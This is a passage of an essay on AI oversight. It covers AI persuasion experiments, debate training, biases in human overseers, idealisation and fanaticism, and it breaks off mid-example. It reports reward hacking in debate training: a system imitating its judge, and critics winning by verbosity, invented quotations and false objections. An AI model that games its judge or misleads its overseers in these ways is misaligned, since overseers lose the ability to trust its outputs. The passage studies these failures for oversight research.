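The detective debaters had no special talent for persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people, comparing the persuasiveness of current AI systems with that of ordinary members of the public, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. In the experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again.

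The debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points more than a conversation about something unrelated did, and the AI systems moved opinions by another 4.6 points. Some of the debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have said at each point in their earlier conversations. This didn't significantly improve their results, and the AI kept an advantage of 4.1 points. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to charity.

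Much of the advantage seems to come from the amount of information the AI systems supply. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Knowing more about the issue protected people only a little. The AI systems beat human persuaders by 7.0 points with less knowledgeable participants and by 5.4 points with more knowledgeable ones.

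These policy questions had no agreed right answers, so the experiments show that AI can change people's minds, but not that it can make them less accurate. The AI also had no opponent, which the earlier debate studies suggest makes a big difference. In Khan's experiments, stronger consultants made judges less accurate because judges agreed with them more often, while more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. Persuasive skill can help a judge when both sides have it and the evidence favours one of them.

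Dai's worry about persuasive but wrong moral arguments therefore applies most clearly to an overseer who talks to a single system. Christiano's corrigible system would try not to mislead that overseer, but it might still be much more persuasive than any human adviser. If it made an honest mistake, the overseer would probably accept it.

### Training against a weak judge

Liu and colleagues told their debaters which styles to use, but a trained debater would have to discover them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied what training produces. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge's verdicts serve as the reward. Reward hacking happens when a system learns to earn that reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task well.

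In this study, a Google model learned to solve mathematics problems, with a smaller model that stayed fixed during training as its judge. The judge didn't have the answers, but the researchers did, so they could tell when its verdicts were wrong.

Without a critic, the system's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The system learned to write comments as though it were the judge or a critic, and did so in about 90% of cases by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's reports shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

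The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer when the system also had to face a critic. The system's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained it on the true answers. More importantly, its accuracy stayed close to that peak. Developers who don't have the true answers can't tell when to stop training, so they need a method that doesn't get worse if they train for too long.

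However, the researchers had to restrict the critic to get this result. In early trials its criticisms grew much longer, though nobody had told it to be verbose, and it soon won almost every time by exploiting the judge's preference for length. The researchers solved this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, which also left the critic less room to explain subtle mistakes. They think debaters will probably learn to manipulate the judge by default unless designers add restrictions like this. In the detective debates, verbosity also had the largest estimated effect on people, although that estimate wasn't significant.

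The researchers also weakened the judge by limiting how much it could reason. The critic then often bluffed, inventing quotations or falsely claiming that the system had misread the question. Letting the system reply made up for much of the judge's weakness. Rebuttals added almost nothing in the programming and logic experiments. They may have helped more here because a judge who can't solve the problem depends more on the debate.

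Another result bears on whether the truth has an advantage. The researchers used the correct answers to reward the critic for convincing the judge of the right verdict, whether the system's solution was right or wrong. The critic improved only slowly. In a separate test, it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, so its difficulty was in persuading the judge.

A study by Wells and colleagues from around the same time had a less favourable result. Debate training made the system's answers more accurate, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with false objections. Kenton and colleagues note that the system in that study had little left to learn on its easier problems, and they think this led the researchers to restrict its reasoning artificially. These differences may or may not explain why the critic behaved worse.

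Both studies used AI judges. Kenton and colleagues point out that their judge and system had similar designs and training, while a person overseeing a far more capable system might fail in different ways. People can also learn from being fooled, which this judge couldn't do. But if a model trained to imitate the human judge decided most debates, it couldn't learn from being fooled between updates either, and it would have learned the human's biases.

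### From paid volunteers to trained overseers

None of these studies gave the human judges serious training. Liu and colleagues' participants had one practice round with feedback, then judged a single debate, in a session of about 15 minutes that paid $4.50, plus 50 cents if they were right. The freelancers researching law and Lojban did about 16 hours of work each, but they followed written instructions and didn't take a course in weighing evidence. An organisation that depended on its overseers could choose them carefully and give them months of practice on problems with known answers.

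Some results suggest that teaching judges what to look for would help. In the detective study, participants who explained their verdict in terms of physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other things, such as motive. The 30% who identified which side was using a biased style were less likely to choose that side (48% compared with 63%). But participants answered questions about their reasons and the sides' styles after giving their verdict, and people who have just rejected an argument may be more likely to call it biased. The results don't show that teaching the other participants to look for physical evidence or slanted arguments would have made them more accurate.

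Experience in other professions suggests that training has limits. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that courtroom judges are swayed by anchoring and make statistical mistakes despite years of training and practice. Checklists have made their decisions more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate, since a checklist could also make everyone repeat the same mistake. Liu and colleagues suggest testing whether debate judges do better if they have to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections before giving a verdict.

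Short experiments could also make people look more reliable than they would be in practice. Participants judged new cases from debaters who had never practised on those participants. In a real training run, the system would face the same overseers, or a model of them, many thousands of times, and would learn whatever worked on them. An overseer who had learned to discount jargon might have another weakness that nobody had thought to test.

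A more informative experiment would train judges for months, then test them against debaters trained to mislead them, using questions that outside experts could answer and that the judges cared about. Liu and colleagues' participants had only 50 cents at stake when they judged who had committed a fictional crime, so their mistakes are weak evidence of how they would judge a question on which their church, their party or they themselves, in past work, had already taken a side.

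## Whether religious, factional and self-image commitments bend judgements of fact

If value commitments make people look for flaws in unwelcome evidence, a good critic might correct an overseer's ignorance but still fail to correct their judgement on questions where those commitments matter.

Very few experiments have used AI debates to test whether these commitments bend judgements of fact, so most of the evidence comes from psychology. In both kinds of study, a wrong answer doesn't show why someone gave it. People who resist evidence because they dislike its conclusion can look much like people who started with a different belief and updated it sensibly.

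### COVID-19 sceptics as debate judges

The closest test is *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, by Salman Rahman and colleagues. They surveyed 650 Americans and selected 68 as judges. Half had mainstream views about COVID-19, and the rest were sceptics, who believed the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work.

The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Each judge gave a verdict and a confidence rating, had three rounds of discussion with AI systems, and then answered again. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o debated. In another 448, one copy acted as a consultant whose assigned answer was wrong half the time. The AI systems could cite both reliable sources and misinformation, and the judges could ask questions but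 not check the sources.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Final advantage of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | about 10 points |

Debate made both mainstream judges and sceptics about seven points more accurate. Accuracy was 15.2 points higher after debate than after consultancy for mainstream judges, and 4.7 points higher for sceptics. These figures differ mainly because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate, so they don't show that debate helped sceptics less.

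The paper also reports the 4.7-point difference inconsistently, as non-significant (p = 0.2) in the text but with p < 0.01 in a figure caption. The figure in the text is much more plausible, because with 216 debate sessions and 221 consultancy sessions the difference has a standard error of about 4.5 points, even before allowing for each judge having done several sessions. The evidence that debate's advantage over consultancy depends on the judge's beliefs is also weak (p = 0.13).

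Consultancy seems to have hurt mainstream judges because they were easier to talk out of a correct answer. When the consultant argued against a correct first answer, 39.5% of mainstream judges kept it, compared with 60.9% of sceptics. When the consultant argued against a wrong first answer, 77.5% of mainstream judges and 72.1% of sceptics switched to the right one. Sceptics therefore accepted good arguments about as often as mainstream judges did, and bad ones less often. Perhaps people who distrust official accounts also distrust chatbots. Each percentage comes from only 40 to 76 sessions, so the pattern may not replicate. Still, it suggests that a committed overseer might sometimes resist the persuasive but mistaken arguments that worry Dai.

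The comparison between debate and consultancy has a weakness too. All 68 judges did consultancy first, and Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully. Practice and selection could explain part of debate's advantage, although the judges' accuracy before each kind of session was similar.

A bigger problem is that the sceptics started only two to four points less accurate than the mainstream judges, so their beliefs about the pandemic had little effect on their first answers. Sceptics could accept some of the claims without giving up any of those beliefs. One was about whether flight had helped bats evolve protection against viruses, and another was about antibody levels in men and women. The experiment is good evidence that debate can help people with sceptical views, but weaker evidence that it can change their minds about something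 that threatens those views.

### Judges who start out confident

Initial confidence made a clearer difference than group membership. Among judges whose first answer was wrong, debate corrected 61.5% of those with low confidence (up to 40 out of 100), 50.0% of those with moderate confidence and 33.3% of those with strong confidence (above 70). Consultancy corrected 41.9% of those with strong confidence, though the difference from debate was not significant.

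Confident judges were still more accurate overall after debate (70.7%) than after consultancy (63.4%), mainly because fewer of them abandoned a correct answer. Among confident judges who started out right, 13.1% changed to a wrong answer after debate, compared with 26.7% after consultancy.

People can also be confidently wrong about things that don't matter to them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, about half the human judges started with a false general belief about an unfamiliar technology, such as the belief that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Few people would have a social reason to keep that belief. Judges with low initial confidence gained about four points more from debate than those with high confidence, but this difference was not significant.

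The same study tested whether a correction carries over to related claims. Some judges read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. In the repository case, an honest debater might persuade the religious overseer about one fault and then have to start again with the next.

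### AI judges that play the part of a sceptic

Rahman and colleagues also gave AI judges the demographic details and survey answers of their human participants. After debate, these AI judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the judge's supposed background and 77.3% when they didn't. The human judges scored 70.1%, and GPT-4o without a persona scored 69.8%.

The personas did not make the AI judges decide as the people had. An AI judge agreed with the corresponding human's verdict after debate 66.1% of the time with a persona and 67.9% without one. The AI judge also had nothing to lose by changing its answer, so its accuracy with a persona doesn't show how a real sceptic would respond to the same arguments. These results therefore don't show that developers could replace a committed person with an AI imitation that has the same outlook and better judgement.

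When researchers give AI judges imitation beliefs, the results depend heavily on how they do it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* instructed AI judges to hold a particular false belief but to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. After debate, accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge and rose from 3.5% to 20.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers acknowledge that the judges may simply have been resolving two conflicting instructions. The AI judges in both studies provide little evidence about human stubbornness.

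### Party loyalty and a table of numbers

Psychologists have tested the effect of party loyalty more directly, by giving people the same figures and changing only what the figures are about. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) showed 1,111 American adults the results of an invented study and asked which conclusion the results supported. For some participants the study tested a cream for skin rashes, and for others it compared crime in cities with and without bans on concealed handguns.

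In an example from *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75. It rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. The figures favour gun control, because crime rose in 75% of the cities with it and 84% of those without it. Many people compare only 223 with 107 and conclude that gun control increases crime. Kahan and colleagues swapped the column headings for some participants, so that the same numbers supported the opposite conclusion.

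They also measured numeracy (skill with numbers and willingness to use it). On the skin cream problem, more numerate people did better, and politics made no meaningful difference. On the gun ban problem, numeracy helped mainly when the right answer suited the participant's politics. Among highly numerate participants, those whose politics it suited were 45 percentage points more likely to find the right answer than those whose politics it did not, compared with a gap of 25 points among less numerate participants.

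Kahan and colleagues explain this as "identity-protective cognition". On their account, a private citizen's opinion about gun control has almost no effect on crime, but they can lose friends, trust or even work if their group rejects that opinion. It therefore makes sense for each individual to reason towards the group's view. People stop at the obvious reading of the table when it suits them, but a numerate person who dislikes that reading keeps working and finds the correct answer, which is the one they wanted. If this is right, it is another reason to worry about the engineer, who is the best of the three repository overseers at finding reasons to reject bad news.

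However, this part of the result has replicated poorly. Kahan and Peters suggested that some failures came from small or unrepresentative samples, and *Key Insight* (2017), a guest post on Kahan's website, questioned whether one early failed replication was convincing. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, tried to settle the question with a nationally representative sample of 2,355 Americans, about twice as many as in the original study. One of the original authors agreed beforehand that the sample was representative enough. Participants saw the same numbers, applied to one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

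More numerate participants did better by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the right answer suited them. On gun control, the gap between welcome and unwelcome answers was 19 points among less numerate participants and 2 points among more numerate ones, the reverse of Kahan's pattern, though this difference was not significant. Stagnaro and colleagues count one successful independent replication (in Australia), six failures and three mixed results. One of the failures they list, *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, gave 1,114 people tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and other COVID-19 topics and found no significant differences between Democrats and Republicans.

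The simpler effect of party loyalty did replicate. Across the five topics, participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their political side (95% confidence interval 5.2 to 13.5). The biased debating styles that Liu and colleagues tested had an effect of about the same size. The results suggest that teaching overseers statistics would make them more accurate without making them more partisan, but that some of the partisan gap would remain.

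### Paying people to be right

If people give their party's answer because they lose nothing by being wrong, money might change what they say. In a 2015 paper, *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, John Bullock and colleagues offered Americans small payments for correct answers to factual questions on which Democrats and Republicans tend to disagree. The payments shrank the gap between the parties by more than half, and by about 80% when people could also earn something by admitting that they didn't know. Steve Rathje and colleagues found a smaller effect in 2023, when payments of up to a dollar for correctly judging the accuracy of news headlines reduced partisan bias by about 30%.

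In *The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19*, Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina added payments to a version of Kahan's experiment. Stagnaro and colleagues list the study among the failures to replicate motivated numeracy, so it is not a good test of whether money removes the effect.

The payment results suggest that some partisan answers aren't sincere mistakes. People may know the accepted answer, or know that they are unsure, and support their side anyway. This is probably the easiest kind of error for designers of an oversight procedure to reduce. They could mix in questions with known answers and pay overseers for accuracy on those.

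Paying people for correct answers can't give them beliefs they don't have. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study could earn $15 for each correct answer, but they still became more confident in wrong ones. An overseer who recognises which questions have known answers might also answer those carefully and answer the rest out of loyalty.

### Defending a past decision

The engineer in the repository case has no factional loyalty to protect, but new measurements contradict her own report. Researchers study this kind of pressure in work on escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more into a failing course of action because one chose it.

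In Barry Staw's 1976 experiment, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, business students played an executive who had to give research money to one of a company's two divisions. Some made the first choice themselves, and others learned that a predecessor had made it. When the chosen division then did badly, students who had chosen it gave it about $13 million of the next $20 million, while those who had inherited the choice gave it about $9 million.

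Rating an employee's performance is closer to judging a fact than giving money to a failing project is. In a 1982 experiment by Max Bazerman and colleagues, people who had decided to promote an employee later rated that employee's poor performance more favourably, and predicted better future results, than people who learned that someone else had made the decision. The engineer's estimate of how long the canisters will last is a prediction of the same general kind.

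Later studies had mixed results. In 1993, J. Scott Armstrong and colleagues found little sign of escalation in seven comparisons with 365 participants. A 2012 meta-analysis led by Dustin Sleesman found that, on average, people who were responsible for the first decision escalated more. Pride may not fully explain this. A student who chose a division presumably thought it was the better one, and could reasonably need more bad news than a newcomer before giving up on it.

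If self-image causes the bias, reassuring people about themselves should make them fairer. In self-affirmation experiments, participants first write about something they value that is unrelated to the issue, such as their friendships or sense of humour. In 2000, Geoffrey Cohen and colleagues reported that people who did this were less biased when they read evidence against their views on capital punishment. But in 2022, Benjamin Lyons and colleagues published studies by several research teams that tested various affirmation exercises on political outcomes, including factual beliefs, and the exercises consistently had little effect. Asking the engineer to write about her friendships before she reads the corrosion data would be easy, but it isn't a reliable way to reduce her bias.

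### Evidence against a religious doctrine

People can know the scientific answer to a question without believing it. In a large American survey in 2012, 48% of people said it was true that human beings developed from earlier species of animals. When the question began with "according to the theory of evolution", 72% said it was true. Up to a quarter of Americans may know the scientific answer and not accept it. The survey didn't cover their reasons, but religious belief is an obvious explanation for many of them.

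This offers a partial way around the religious overseer's doctrine. The designers could ask what age the standard dating methods give for the rock, instead of asking how old it is. The overseer could answer correctly without giving up any belief, and a system trained on the answer would learn what geologists have found. Someone would still have to decide whether to use that age in the safety calculation, and the doctrine would matter again in that decision.

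In an older experiment, C. Daniel Batson (1975) tested how people respond to evidence that is hard to avoid. He asked 50 girls at a church youth programme to declare publicly whether they believed in the divinity of Jesus. He then gave them an invented news report of newly found documents, which claimed that the resurrection was a fraud. Most of the believers didn't accept the report. The few who did said afterwards that they believed more strongly than before.

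If that result is right, it is hard to explain as sensible updating, because evidence against a belief shouldn't strengthen it. But this group had only about a dozen girls, and they weren't randomly selected from the believers. We can't predict from them how religious adults would judge technical evidence, especially since those adults would usually have less at stake in a question about rock than in one about the resurrection.

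### Resistance or a different starting point

Much of this evidence could be explained either by motivated reasoning, in which people give evidence less weight because they dislike its conclusion, or by ordinary updating, in which they weigh the evidence fairly but start from different prior beliefs.

In the party member's third borehole, the water seems to move fast. If a faulty instrument would give this reading 5% of the time where the water is slow, and fast water would give it 60% of the time, the reading is 12 times as likely when the water is fast. Someone who was 95% sure that the water was slow should still be 61% sure after the reading, because it reduces the odds in favour of slow from 19:1 to 19:12. Someone who was only 60% sure should drop to 11%.

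The first person looks stubborn but has made no mistake in reasoning. If a second, independent borehole gives a similar reading, this person's confidence should fall to about 12%, and the two people will mostly agree.

A motivated reasoner might instead find some fault with every unwelcome reading and treat each as only 1.2 times more likely if the water is fast. Starting from the same 95%, they would still be about 75% confident after ten such readings. Enough evidence would eventually change both people's minds, but the motivated reasoner may need far more than anyone can collect.

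Ordinary updating and motivated reasoning may be impossible to tell apart after a single reading. For example, ordinary updating predicts Rahman's confidence results, because people who start out surer need more evidence to change their minds. Motivated reasoning also predicts them if people are most confident about the things they care about. The sceptics as a group, though, gained as much from debate as anyone else, so they showed no sign of special resistance.

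Stagnaro and colleagues tried to separate the effect of political allegiance from that of prior belief by measuring what participants believed about the topic beforehand. With prior belief accounted for, participants were still 8.1 points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their political side. They were also 6.1 points more likely to answer correctly when the answer matched their prior belief.

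This is moderately good evidence that both things happen. It is stronger because participants only had to say what the table showed. Someone who is sure that gun control works has a reason to doubt a study that finds otherwise, but not to misread its numbers. But people may fall back on their beliefs when a calculation is hard, without any wish to protect them. A short survey also measures beliefs imperfectly, so some of the 8.1 points may reflect prior beliefs that the survey missed.

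### What the difference means for oversight

If overseers are updating normally from a mistaken starting point, amplification and debate should be able to help them. Designers can provide more evidence from independent sources, and debaters can start from premises the judge already accepts. Lang and Forré's proposal should also work better, because designers can correct for a stable belief once they identify it. Such overseers may also be useful critics, since they will demand strong evidence for claims that others take for granted.

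Further evidence helps a motivated overseer much less. Hiding which answer the overseer would welcome would be more useful, and Christiano's small questions can sometimes do this. Keeping verdicts private might also help if the overseer fears their group's disapproval. Without such measures, a debater could exploit the overseer's commitment as Liu and colleagues' debaters exploited ordinary biases, and would have an incentive to do so whenever the overseer would welcome the false answer.

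The designers could use Kahan's method of swapping the headings to find out which kind of overseer they have. They would first ask the party member how fast he expects water to move at his party's site and at a rival's. They would then show him the same borehole readings twice, some weeks apart, labelled once as data from each site. If he expects the same speed at both but doubts the fast reading only at his own site, he is probably protecting the site. If he expects slower water at his own site and says why, they can check his reasons.

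The difference also affects what the system learns, since a motivated overseer may teach it a wrong fact and train it to resist correction.

Being an overseer might reduce the motive. Kahan and colleagues write about citizens whose opinions change nothing, whereas an overseer's answer could affect whether a government buries waste in the wrong place, which is a strong reason to get it right. But an overseer who gives one answer among many thousands, and never learns what the system did with it, may feel no more responsible than those citizens do.

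### From a survey answer to a real sacrifice

None of these experiments tested people with much to lose. Rahman's sceptics were selected through an online survey and gave their verdicts to researchers they would never meet, so they could change their minds about masks without anyone in their family, church or workplace finding out. Kahan and colleagues divided their participants at the average of a political scale, so many of their "conservative Republicans" and "liberal Democrats" were probably moderates. The students in Staw's experiment had played the role of executives for less than an hour.

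Kahan's theory explains resistance by what people stand to lose, so it implies that someone who has left a job over a vaccine rule, or whose whole family belongs to the same congregation, should resist much more than the people Stagnaro and colleagues studied. The 9-point gap they measured may therefore be far too low for such a person. It could also be the wrong kind of measure, since some people refuse to trade certain values for anything.

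But even a very strong commitment affects only some questions. Kahan and colleagues stress that few factual questions ever become symbols of loyalty to a group. They note that Americans divide along political lines over whether it is safe to bury nuclear waste deep underground, but not over whether antibiotics work against bacterial infections.

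## Whether committed overseers would revise their values on reflection

The party member could learn how fast the water moves from another borehole, but no measurement can settle how much radiation a government may let people receive 80,000 years from now. If two overseers disagree about that limit, a debate might only clarify their disagreement. One common answer is idealisation, in which the AI system serves what the overseers would want after reflection, even where this differs from what they want today.

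### What idealisation promises

The best-known version is Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", in which an AI system would act on what people would want if they knew more, reflected more and were more like the people they wish they were. The designers wouldn't need to know the right answer about future generations or impose their own answer. They could also accept an overseer whose present values are poor, as long as reflection would improve them.

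Shah at first doubted that people reflecting in a safe, artificial setting would judge real situations well. He cited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who thought waterboarding was an acceptable way to interrogate people until he underwent it himself. Christiano answered that idealised people can choose any experience they believe would improve their views. Dai added that they could wait until they were ready for it, and Shah accepted this.

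But this leaves the choice of experiences to people's existing judgement. Someone who regards doubt as a sin may choose to reflect through prayer, among fellow believers, without reading any critics. After a thousand years of this, they might understand the doctrine far better and believe it even more firmly. It isn't obvious why their conclusion should count for less than anyone else's.

### What believers might want from AI

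Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thinks alignment researchers have largely ignored what religious people want. In a 2022 essay he cited a survey of effective altruists, members of a movement that includes many alignment researchers, in which 86% were atheist, agnostic or non-religious. He says over 80% of people worldwide are religious, and many of them believe their most important values come from God. Researchers who say they want AI to share human values can't justify leaving these out on the grounds that they don't hold them themselves.

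Miller doesn't think they can wait for religion to fade either, since it is declining mostly in rich countries with low birth rates. Nigeria is about 92% religious, and he cites a projection that its population will grow from 219 million in 2022 to 401 million in 2050.

He also suspects that religious values are harder to align AI with than the ones researchers usually discuss, such as staying alive, getting the right pizza or not having a vase knocked over. A devout Buddhist may want to stop having strong preferences at all. To a devout Christian or Muslim, anything an AI system does in this life may matter less than a trillionth as much as reaching heaven, and nobody has data on where souls go after death. Miller says that researchers haven't solved the alignment problem if they can't align AI with these values.

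That conclusion depends on what alignment means. Under Christiano's definition, a system that tries to help a believer reach heaven is aligned with that believer, even though nobody can check whether its help works. The system could remind the believer to pray or help them study scripture without knowing anything about souls.

The complaint about neglect is harder to answer. Suppose a woman asks an AI system to help her give all her savings to a monastery. If its overseers are all secular, they may have taught it to treat such requests as financial mistakes. They might be reluctant to correct this systematic error if they think of themselves as unusually rational. Miller, himself an atheist, says he is at most 70% confident in any of his arguments, but there would still be a gap in religious belief between the field and the rest of the world even if his figures were considerably wrong.

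### Whether AI should teach people to reason

Dai agreed that religious values are a serious difficulty, but he had the opposite worry, that an AI system might serve these values "blindly", for example by locking people into their current beliefs because they seem to value faith. He tentatively suggested that if researchers came to understand what good reasoning is, AI could encourage people to practise it, and that people would then eventually abandon false religious beliefs and any values that depend on them.

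Miller replied that this would be a technology for changing people's values on a mass scale, no longer alignment, and compared it to political indoctrination. Dai thought the two were different because indoctrination promotes particular conclusions, such as a view on income redistribution, whereas what he calls "metaphilosophical paternalism" promotes good ways of forming beliefs. He would want this paternalism only after someone had solved metaphilosophy, which he thinks is very unlikely to happen before AI reaches human level. He expects indoctrination instead, because institutions have strong incentives to use AI that way, and he doesn't know how to prevent it.

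Miller then pointed out that believers have their own idea of good reasoning. They may put faith above reason, tradition above open-mindedness and revelation above observation. A system that teaches them to follow the evidence therefore favors a different idea of good reasoning from theirs. Dai can still say that some methods really are better than others, but the designers would need reasons for this that don't just restate their own commitments. Dai admits that nobody has a thorough account of good reasoning yet.

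A less intrusive system could hold people only to standards they already accept. It might tell a believer that two of their moral views conflict, or that a verse they rely on is mistranslated. This would correct some errors without overriding anyone, but it would do little to change a belief that those standards protect from challenge.

Dai had also raised the problem with Christiano. As Dai remembers it, Christiano aims to align AI with people's current values and doesn't think many people would want a system to lock in their beliefs. Dai finds it hard to understand why the problem doesn't worry alignment researchers more.

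### Protecting a belief from reflection

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, expects many people to want that. He imagines a future that has avoided the more obvious dangers. Neither AI nor a dictator has seized power, people share the wealth widely enough that nobody needs a job, and governments leave people fairly free to decide what their AI systems shield them from.

In this future, AI makes the outside world more frightening, because every film, advert or flirtation might be an expert attempt at manipulation. It also makes isolation much easier. Parents who want to keep their children away from mainstream culture currently have to vet every book and often settle for worse substitutes. AI could write them ten thousand gripping novels that suit their values, teach their children university-level calculus without mentioning evolution, and read every message the children send. The children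 would also lose less by being isolated, since they wouldn't need mainstream qualifications to earn a living.

In one of his examples, a pastor asks an AI system how it will affect his congregation's faith. The system says this depends on how they use it. At the pastor's request, it recommends content filters, lessons that prepare young people to resist doubt, and ways to monitor them. Those who follow the advice keep their faith for a very long time. If people also stop dying of old age, the elders who made the rules might still be enforcing them in the year 3025. The system is honest and does what the pastor asks, so it could be fully aligned with him.

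Many of Shlegeris's friends think such congregations would change, because people who thought carefully would want their beliefs to follow reason. He thinks his friends assume everyone is like them. He says most people would rather keep a belief central to their identity than accept a principle such as "believe what you'd believe if you were smarter and more informed". If an AI system told them that their faith was unfounded, he says, they would switch to a competing system that didn't.

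Shlegeris isn't confident about this future and gives no data on how common the attitude is, but some survey evidence supports his view. About 20% of people in Western societies don't think that evidence should determine their beliefs, and 30% of Americans say they would side with their religion if it conflicted with science. In Pakistan, over 90% agree that religion is always right in such a conflict. Many people therefore reject part of the idea behind idealisation, at least in surveys. The surveys don't show what they would think after years of reflection, and some respondents may have answered out of loyalty, as people sometimes do on political questions.

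Shlegeris also describes what people would choose, whereas idealisation concerns what they would conclude. A member of the congregation might refuse to read its critics, yet be glad afterwards if she had read them. Idealisation will change very little if the designers go by her refusal, but the system will override what she asked for if they go by her later gladness. Her gladness is also an unreliable guide, because people who have just joined a cult are often glad they did.

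### Ideological fanaticism

David Althaus and colleagues have studied the most dangerous form of this resistance in a long essay on ideological fanaticism. They define it by three features:

- absolute certainty about facts and morals
- a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them"
- a willingness to use any means, including extreme violence

The worst cases need all three traits. A Nazi who was open to evidence might change his mind, and one who would never use violence would do much less harm. By this definition, strong convictions alone don't make someone a fanatic, and most devout people aren't fanatics. Althaus and colleagues cite Martin Luther King Jr., who held radical views for his time but remained open to evidence, worked with people of other races and opposed violence.

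By one estimate, fanatics were responsible for about 174 million deaths since 1800, or 69% of all deaths from mass violence, though many of the classifications are uncertain. The same source estimates that between 500 million and a billion people hold fanatical views today. That figure is based mainly on surveys about support for ideological violence and depends heavily on the threshold for counting someone as fanatical.

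Althaus and colleagues' main argument against relying on idealisation is that many fanatics would want to become more devout and free of all doubt, rather than more humble or reflective. They imagine the leader of a theocratic state who gains control of a superintelligent AI system in 2040, after overseeing thousands of executions. If he learned the truth, he would learn that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. A system that aimed to give him what he really wanted might spare him this and change the world to match his beliefs.

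Other features of fanaticism could make the result worse for everyone else. Fanatics tend to regard compromise as betrayal, so people with other values can't easily bargain with them. Members of a movement may also compete to prove their loyalty, which makes its demands more extreme over time. Replacing the leader's preferences with a written set of principles would help only if fanatics didn't choose the principles.

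Some overseers may also want things that others would not accept under any bargain. Althaus and colleagues surveyed 3,082 people in six countries and analysed the 1,084 who met their inclusion criteria. Depending on the country, between 11% and 25% of these agreed that people should create hell if it didn't exist, and in other answers endorsed eternal, unbearable punishment for at least 1% of humanity. The samples weren't representative, and people were answering strange hypothetical questions online, so the results are weak evidence of what anyone would do.

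The argument gives good reason to doubt that reflection would reform every fanatic. It doesn't show how many would change, and Althaus and colleagues accept that many can. In an overseer, a fanatic's certainty may matter more than hatred or violence, because someone who is neither hateful nor violent could still teach a system that some questions should never be reconsidered.

### Assumptions that pass for common sense

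An Indonesian doctoral student in sociology objected in the comments that the essay concentrates on zealots and overlooks the less obvious danger that people may come to see one way of thinking as neutral and rational, and then stop noticing that it could be wrong. The student cited several theorists of this process, including Antonio Gramsci, who described how ruling groups win consent by making their ideas seem like common sense. In 1965–66, the United States supported anti-communist purges in Indonesia that killed between 500,000 and a million people, while presenting liberal democracy as a path to freedom for everyone.

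One of the essay's authors condemned the American role but blamed it on fanatical anti-communism, and said that liberal principles give people grounds to condemn the killings. Another commenter replied that communists have also criticised Stalin on communist grounds, and that liberals are sometimes too quick to treat their own side's crimes as accidents. The author agreed that liberals shouldn't be complacent, but thought it mattered that liberal governments have to hide such actions from their own legislatures and press, which can later expose them, whereas Leninist governments remove these checks by design.

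This is a reasonable defence of liberal institutions, but it doesn't help much with overseers. An AI company's reviewers have no free press or opposition party inside the training process unless someone builds an equivalent. If they all assume that people in the distant future matter less than people today, none of them will think to question it. The religious overseer would fail a test for fanaticism that the reviewers would pass, but she and the designers at least know which beliefs she is protecting.

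### Offers that harden a commitment

Designers might try to give a committed overseer a reason to reconsider, such as a bonus or evidence that a different answer would benefit everyone. Experiments on sacred values, which people refuse to trade for money or other practical benefits, suggest this can backfire.

For *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007), Ginges, Atran and colleagues surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. About half of the students supported Hamas or its ally Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed compromise on the issues in question. The researchers classed participants as "moral absolutists" if they would refuse a trade however much it benefited their people. This group made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and around 80% of the refugees.

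Each participant read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In one experiment with students, the versions were:

- **Basic deal:** Palestinians would recognise the Jewish people's sacred and historic right to Israel, and would have their own state in 99% of the West Bank and Gaza.
- **Deal with money:** Israel would also pay Palestine $1 billion a year for ten years.
- **Deal with a symbolic concession:** Israel would pay nothing, but would recognise the Palestinians' right to a state and apologise for the wrongs done to them.

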